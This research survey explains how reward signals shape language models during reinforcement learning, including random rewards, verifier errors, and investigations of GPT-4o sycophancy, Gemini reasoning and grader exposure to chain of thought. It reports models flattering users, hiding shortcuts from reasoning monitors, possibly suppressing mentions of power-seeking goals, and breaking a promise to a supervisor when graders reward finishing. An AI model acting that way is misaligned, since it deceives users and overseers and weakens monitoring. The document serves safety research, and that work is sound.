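GRPO uses clipping to limit how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which seems to help it with maths, so amplifying this habit would raise its score.

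The model may have seen the test questions before, a problem called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers showed the models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of problems and Llama for 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat format sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, so part of the apparent improvement may come from an unfairly low starting point.

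**Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal. They also saw gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a separate family of reasoning models, and contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain those gains. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong completions that could be reinforced by chance. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to training heuristics and flaws in evaluation.

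A newer study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows that none of these explanations is complete. It used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised, and two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. One version was from the end of general pre-training, and the other was from shortly after, when training had moved on to a more focused mix of data. Both trained on the same completions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

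| Completions written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of completions. Both versions had the same number of wrong completions rewarded by chance, so the strength of the model that wrote the completions cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it wasn't yet using, and that some random updates brought them out.

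The best runs make the effect look larger than it usually is. In the second row, one run rose by 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average. Picking out the successful run also requires knowing the right answers. The last row is stronger evidence because the 15 runs other than its best still gained almost 12 points on average.

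The dispute is unresolved, but it already affects how to interpret a rising benchmark score. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and from that figure alone Shao and colleagues might have concluded that the reward was sound. Correct rewards raised accuracy only 7.7 points more. Developers therefore need to compare a new reward with a random one before crediting it with an improvement, preferably on more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

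### What the training record cannot reveal

Benchmarks at least use correct answers. Without them, a developer cannot, in general, detect rewarded errors from the completions, rewards and updates that training produces, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

Suppose a policy must transform a string of digits and the checker looks only at the last two. The right output is 481572 and the policy writes 999972, which earns the reward. Now compare two cases:

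- In case A, the designers need only the last two digits, so every completion the checker accepts is right.
- In case B, they need the whole string, so 999972 is a rewarded error.

Both runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers. The policy therefore writes the same first completion, the same checker gives it the same reward, and the training algorithm makes the same update. Every later step matches for the same reason, so the two records are identical, including every weight and gradient.

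An alarm that uses only this record goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate in case B equals its false-alarm rate in case A. Knowing that some errors exist doesn't show which completions are wrong, because for any accepted completion there is a case in which it is right and another, with the same record, in which it is wrong.

The same argument limits attempts to fix the problem. Two cases can differ only in which rewarded answers are right and which are errors, so an update that makes errors rarer in one case makes right answers rarer in the other. A KL penalty cannot avoid this, because it depends only on the policy and its starting point.

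The proof resembles the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, and its conclusion can be avoided in a similar way. It applies to methods whose only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. A person who knows that the task needs six digits can rule out case A by reading a few completions. Without that knowledge, even a full account of where the rewards came from would not distinguish the two cases, since both use the same checker.

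Moya and colleagues also studied when rewarded errors spread. Right answers and rewarded errors receive the same reward, but their proportions can still change. In the simplest example, a question has one right completion, one rewarded error and one rejected completion, and the policy can adjust each independently. The error's share of the accepted completions then grows whenever the error is already more common than the right answer.

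In a larger simulation, the reward rose whether 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the accepted completions were errors at the start. Correctness rose at 10 per cent, rose and then fell at 30 per cent, and fell throughout at 50 per cent.

### Correcting training with audits

Some information about correctness has to come from outside the checker. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

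Moya and colleagues use *audits*, which reveal whether individual accepted completions are right, to push directly against the errors. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a completion, g the probability of a right one and h the probability of a rewarded error. They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer, so p = g + h. Ordinary training follows the gradient of p, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. The corrected update is:

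```
update = ∇p − λ × (the part of ∇h at right angles to ∇p)
```

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Simply pushing h down could also make right answers that share features with the errors less likely. Keeping only the part of the correction at right angles to ∇p prevents this, because that part has no immediate effect on acceptance. Since p = g + h, any fall in h from the correction comes with an equal rise in g.

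The guarantee has several conditions:

- The correction must be stronger than the reward's own push towards errors, or h can keep growing.
- The audits must cover all the rewarded errors that the policy produces. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors point the correction in roughly the right direction.
- The audit labels must be accurate and the checker must not change.
- The updates must follow exact gradients in tiny steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples and takes larger steps.

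The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with larger, sampled updates on the digit task. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent right answers, 30 per cent rewarded errors and 40 per cent rejected answers.

After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of completions on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were right. With the correction and an audit of every accepted completion, 97.2 per cent were right. With the correction and an audit of a random quarter of accepted completions, 95.2 per cent were right.

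The problem is easier in this experiment than it would usually be. The model had already learned the error, so audits found plenty of examples from the start, and a program could label each one perfectly. Rare errors would be harder to correct, because a small random sample of audits gives a noisy estimate of which direction to push the model.

Auditing a quarter of accepted completions could also take a lot of work when only people can judge correctness. A run the size of Egashira and colleagues', with 256 completions per step for 500 steps, would need 28,800 human labels if the checker accepted 90 per cent of completions.

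## Tracing where reward comes from, in four cases from 2025 and 2026

Unlike researchers who plant an error in a checker, the developers of a commercial model usually don't know where the fault is. Sometimes they see odd behaviour and have to work out which of many rewards encouraged it. Other times they find a fault in the rewards and have to work out whether it changed the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described investigations of both kinds since 2025.

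### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

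OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the update's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

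Two changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid reply to a bad business plan 0.20 points above a flattering one. A new component and another change each favour the flattering reply by 0.12. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores 0.08 higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher.

OpenAI knew before the launch that it had added a reward based on ratings, but it had no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so it was a poor way to detect a bias in that data.

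The rollback fixed the behaviour, but it reversed every change at once, so it is not evidence of which change was the cause. OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the ratings, and it says memory may also have contributed in some cases. It is therefore uncertain how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had also promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful,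 since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two positions are compatible, because a thumbs-down can point to a real mistake even if a thumbs-up often means only that the user was pleased.

### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

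The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company broke the figures down by ChatGPT's personality setting, which users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with "Nerdy" as in other responses.

That did not yet show that a reward was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful, and a playful model might talk about goblins without any special training. But the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions.

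To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare the scores of reinforcement learning completions that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of completions for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave completions with these words higher scores on average in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in roughly half.

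This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not those outside it, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. The company then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

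It could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI trains new models partly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, some of them written by earlier models. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were legitimate.

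OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. Someone who examined only the rewards used to train GPT-5.5 might not have found the source, because a model can also learn a habit from text that an earlier model wrote.

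The evidence for the source is good but incomplete. Completions that mention goblins probably differ from others in more than that word, so the reward may have favoured a whimsical style in general, with the creatures as a side effect. Swapping "goblin" for a neutral word in the same completion and scoring it again would help show whether the reward favoured the word or the style. OpenAI's account does not include such a test, or a training run without the Nerdy reward.

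### Graders that could read private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour, which may include plans to satisfy a grader without doing the task. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Monitorability* is how well monitoring can reveal particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

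If a grader marks down a completion because its reasoning mentions cheating, the policy can earn a better score by cheating less or by mentioning it less, and the second would make the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the graders' input, but both found in 2026 that some graders had received it.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, received an early draft of OpenAI's May 2026 account and describes the results in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The scan found that language models grading some of the training for recent OpenAI models had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored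 1.5 per cent of the completions.

In this case, OpenAI knew of a fault in the reward but knew of no resulting change in behaviour. According to Redwood, the company looked for an effect in three places.

- **The grader's scores.** OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
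- **The trained models.** A monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- **Separate experiments.** OpenAI tested how much training on the reasoning it takes to change properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model, and the amounts tested were not enough to change those properties.

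Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the discovery had caused. Its remaining concern came from the scale of the training, because an effect too small to measure in a comparison of graders can add up over a very long run.

Suppose two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree on 3 per cent of completions merely because their prompts differ. Comparing graders with and without access then cannot rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1 per cent of scores. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1 per cent of the affected 1.5 per cent would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this was plausibly more training than in almost any of the research on how quickly monitorability declines.

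Redwood also described how serious damage could escape all the measurements. Suppose the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the affected completions, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That would be 15 in every million completions. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, but 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent is 0.0015 per cent.) Over the run, the policy might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

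OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood also thought it unlikely, and estimated a chance of around 3 per cent that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar things. OpenAI's best evidence on scale is its separate experiments, most of which used more affected samples than the real training. However, they did not cover rare admissions, which Redwood pointed out may respond to training at a different speed from the general tone of the reasoning, and Redwood asked for experiments that test these admissions specifically.

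Redwood thought that fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs could harm monitorability more than the accident, as could rewards for the final answer that also change how a model reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI treats greater control as an imperfect sign that the model will be harder to monitor.

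Anthropic reported a larger exposure in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, doing office work and solving a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the code with this access included preference models, which score text as a reward model does. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

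Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the model's reasoning much, but it thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. The test could not show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its written reasoning.

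Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error of this kind at the company, which exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because it was unclear whether avoiding it was a priority. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

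Redwood suggests a simple check, which is to read 100 random samples of the exact input that the scoring function receives. How well this works depends on how common the fault is:

| Share of samples with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random samples include at least one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% |

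Someone reading samples who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the larger Anthropic error. For a fault that affects one sample in 10,000, a reader would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, so an automated scan is more practical. Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few hours of work to notice the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training.

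### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

In one Google training run, reasoning exposed to a scorer clearly did change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought.

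During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. A developer who tracked only the terms in the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

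As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose by 26 per cent. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop is much steeper because it tracks how often certain terms appear, and a model can use them less while still admitting to a shortcut.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence of cause and effect in the four cases, although the runs were small. When the reasoning was visible, the score depended partly on the policy's description of its own work, which is a form of the corrupted reward channel that Everitt and colleagues analysed. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

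The result is consistent with OpenAI's finding of no clear harm. OpenAI's graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, so changing the reasoning would have done little to raise the policy's score. In Google's run, the penalty evidently depended on the content of the reasoning. The share of completions exposed to a scorer is therefore a poor predictor of the damage unless we also know how strongly the score depends on the exposed text.

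### Registers, paired comparisons and rescoring

These investigations relied on a few methods that developers can use on any reward signal. The simplest is a register of reward components, which lists each component's weight, the tasks it applies to and the inputs it receives. The inputs should come from logged calls to the scorer as well as from the design, as in this made-up register for a chat model:

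| Component | Weight | Used on | Intended input | Input in a logged call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness judge | 1.0 | Questions with a reference answer | Question, reference, final answer | As intended |
| Style judge | 0.3 | Chats with the "playful" setting | Prompt, final answer | As intended |
| Shortcut penalty | 0.5 | Programming tasks | Final code, test results | Final code, test results, **written reasoning** |

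A register that listed only the intended inputs would have missed the errors at OpenAI and Anthropic. But even an accurate register shows only what a component can respond to. An entry for GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward would have added nothing to what OpenAI already knew.

A paired comparison measures which features a component rewards in practice. For each task, the developer splits the completions by whether they have a given feature and takes the difference between the two groups' average scores. The developer then combines each component's differences across tasks. OpenAI's goblin audit used this method.

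Comparing completions of the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. Suppose a model writes ten fantasy stories, eight of which mention goblins, and ten answers about tax, one of which mentions them. Every story scores 0.8 and every tax answer scores 0.4, with or without goblins. Across both tasks, the completions that mention goblins average 0.76 and the others average 0.47, but within each task the difference is zero.

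A paired comparison needs a feature to test, and at OpenAI someone had to notice the goblins first. It also leaves open whether the component responds to the feature itself or to something that accompanies it. *Rescoring* deals with that by changing one part of a completion and keeping everything else fixed:

```
effect = score(example, original completion)
         − score(example, the same completion with one part changed)
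```

The changed part can be a word, such as "goblin", or a whole input, such as the chain of thought. To test whether a scorer can see the reasoning, Redwood recommends taking random completions, modifying only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. It won't change if the scorer is built correctly and never receives the reasoning. If the scorer is a judge whose scores vary on the same text, the developer also needs to score unchanged completions twice to measure the normal variation.

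Rescoring can miss very small effects. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two scorings of the same text has a standard deviation of 0.1, and seeing the reasoning shifts scores by 0.001 on average. The standard error after n comparisons is 0.1/√n, so the shift reaches twice the standard error only after about 40,000 comparisons. Training can apply the same shift to far more completions than that, which is Redwood's main objection.

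Random edits may also miss the text that affects the score. If a grader responds only to rare admissions, a developer can insert one into otherwise ordinary reasoning and score both versions. This would directly test one assumption in Redwood's scenario, that the grader lowers its score when the reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power.

These methods all examine the scorer. To find out what a component did to the model, a developer has to train with and without it, as Google did on a small scale in its two runs. For a large commercial model, that can mean repeating a very expensive stage of training.

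### Searching for the completions that taught a behaviour

Developers would also like to know which individual completions taught a model a behaviour, so that they could remove those completions or see what the scorer rewarded. One approach uses gradients, which show the direction in which each completion pushes the model's weights during training. Researchers can compare that direction with the one that would make the behaviour more likely. If the two closely match, the completion may have helped teach the behaviour.

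*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this approach on a behaviour with a known source and introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for such tests. (A rollout is a completion produced in training.) Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first saw ten examples of the link in supervised fine-tuning, then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the completions could earn an 8-point bonus for containing "QZXBT". A good attribution method should pick out the completions that received the bonus.

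In an earlier experiment with nearly the same set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without these completions, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other completions made no difference.

In the main test, each method ranked all the completions from training, and Nautiyal counted how many of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus. A control ranked them by gradient size alone, ignoring the gradient's direction and therefore the behaviour.

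| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's direction | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random order | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

The direction method beat random order by a wide margin, but the control, gradient size alone, did about as well. GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps in which the model was learning something. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps that had changed the model, every method was within about 3 points of chance. This was partly unavoidable because all the completions in a step shared a single combined gradient.

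Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each completion. The training logs had kept only hashes of the completions (short codes computed from the text), so this test used new completions from a version of the model saved at step 100. Each method's score was how often it ranked a completion with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Fluency turned out to be another confounder. By step 100, between 82 and 93 per cent of completions contained "QZXBT", so a completion without it was unusual for the model. Simply ranking completions by how probable the model found their text did at least as well as every gradient method. After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal got these results:

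| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient only | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The three runs differed only in their random seed. Someone who did only the second might conclude that direction reveals the source, but would conclude the opposite from the first. Resampling completions from the second run's saved model lowered the direction score from 0.62 to 0.53. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction must clearly beat both chance and gradient size, which it did not do in any run.

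The gradient for the "QZXBT" token alone was more consistent, pointing partly in the behaviour's direction in all three runs. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). This worked only when Nautiyal computed the behaviour's direction from real responses that contained the word. When the word was just placed at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole completions, where a few important tokens have little influence on the total.

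The study covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. Gradients are also largely unnecessary here, because searching the completions for that word and checking the reward record would find nearly all the boosted ones. OpenAI could trace the goblins in much the same way. Flattery has no such marker, and its sources may not be concentrated in a few completions. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely through a set of preference data that their attribution method could not filter it out without discarding much of the data.

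## Whether knowing the reward tells you what the model has learned

A developer who could trace every reward perfectly would know what the training process selected for, but not what the trained model pursues, because different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour in training. The claim that we must trace reward to know what is being optimised could refer to either what training selects for or what the model pursues.

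### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that researchers often confuse the two. In methods like GRPO, the reward only determines how strongly each completion changes the weights. Leaving out refinements such as clipping, the update for a group of completions c_1 to c_G is:

```
change in weights ∝ A_1 × ∇ log π(c_1) + ... + A_G × ∇ log π(c_G)
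```

Here π(c) is the policy's probability of writing completion c, and ∇ log π(c) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. The reward affects the update only through the advantages A_1 to A_G. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward, let alone want it. Training strengthens whatever computations produced the high-scoring completions.

Turner describes an agent whose trainer presses a reward button each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the reward strengthens computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the agent later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, since that would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

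Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so the resulting policies need not seek reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly care about other things.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner describes arguing with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio over whether reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant the training algorithm and Turner the trained policy, but Turner answered that Bengio's slides were about trained policies.

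A more substantive reply is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, a view that *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) attributes to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, including GRPO. It doesn't cover systems that plan by searching for the highest predicted reward.

The argument is harder to defend for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. Turner had asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls, but some of a language model's early completions may include a thought like "the grader will probably check this", which training can then reinforce. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed such models. He has since said that reward-seeking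 is more likely than he thought, partly because of this earlier training, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly values reward.

Varied training may also favour reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a model that has no suitable habit for a new kind of task but can work out what will score well. The reward then reinforces working out what scores well, which is useful on every task. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this idea in a simple mathematical model, where reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

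Mallen and Shlegeris describe other motivations that could earn just as much reward. A model could have a set of narrow habits that together cover every training task, or a long-term aim that it can advance only by doing well in training. Which one develops also depends on what the model was like beforehand and which behaviours it happened to try. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule reward-seeking out, so researchers have to test for it.

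### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

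The reward contained no error. It rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, as the designers wanted, and produced no false positives. But if the agent reached the coin and the end of the level at the same moment, a reward for reaching the end would have given the same values. With the same random seeds, the training records and the resulting agents would then be identical, as in Moya and colleagues' two cases, although here the reward is correct.

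An agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59.1 per cent would look like partial success at learning the intended goal.

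Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results, because the two goals earned different rewards in those levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

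The reward also doesn't determine which features of a goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

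Brown and Young also trained 96 agents on two goals in sequence. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Knowing only the most recent reward is therefore not enough to tell what an agent prefers. They could predict preferences well from the full sequence of training goals, but only with a model of how agents learn features, which they had fitted to the behaviour of trained agents.

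### The grader gap

In CoinRun, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. The equivalent for a language model is to separate what its grader rewards from what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this. The paper, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

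A simple test for reward-seeking is to mention a grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post, describes a study in which a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such tests are unreliable, though, because models can recognise them. In another case, a model sided with the user because it predicted that the graders would reward that.

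The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer longer for-loops. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference between them is the *grader gap*:

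```
grader gap = share using comprehensions when graders prefer them and users prefer loops
           − share using comprehensions when graders prefer loops and users prefer them
```

The measurement needs an opposing party because a model may assume that everyone shares the grader's taste. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

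Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the graders' favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three stayed small.

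The small gaps suggest that the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints recalled the documents better, because better recall could magnify an existing preference for graders while leaving a preference near zero unchanged. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and judged that none accounted for the increase. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about breaking promises, but mixed on two other tests they analysed closely.

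### Honesty that depends on the grader

The same method can test more serious behaviour than coding style. In one set of documents, graders rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

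| Checkpoint | Graders reward finishing, leadership wants honesty | Graders reward honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
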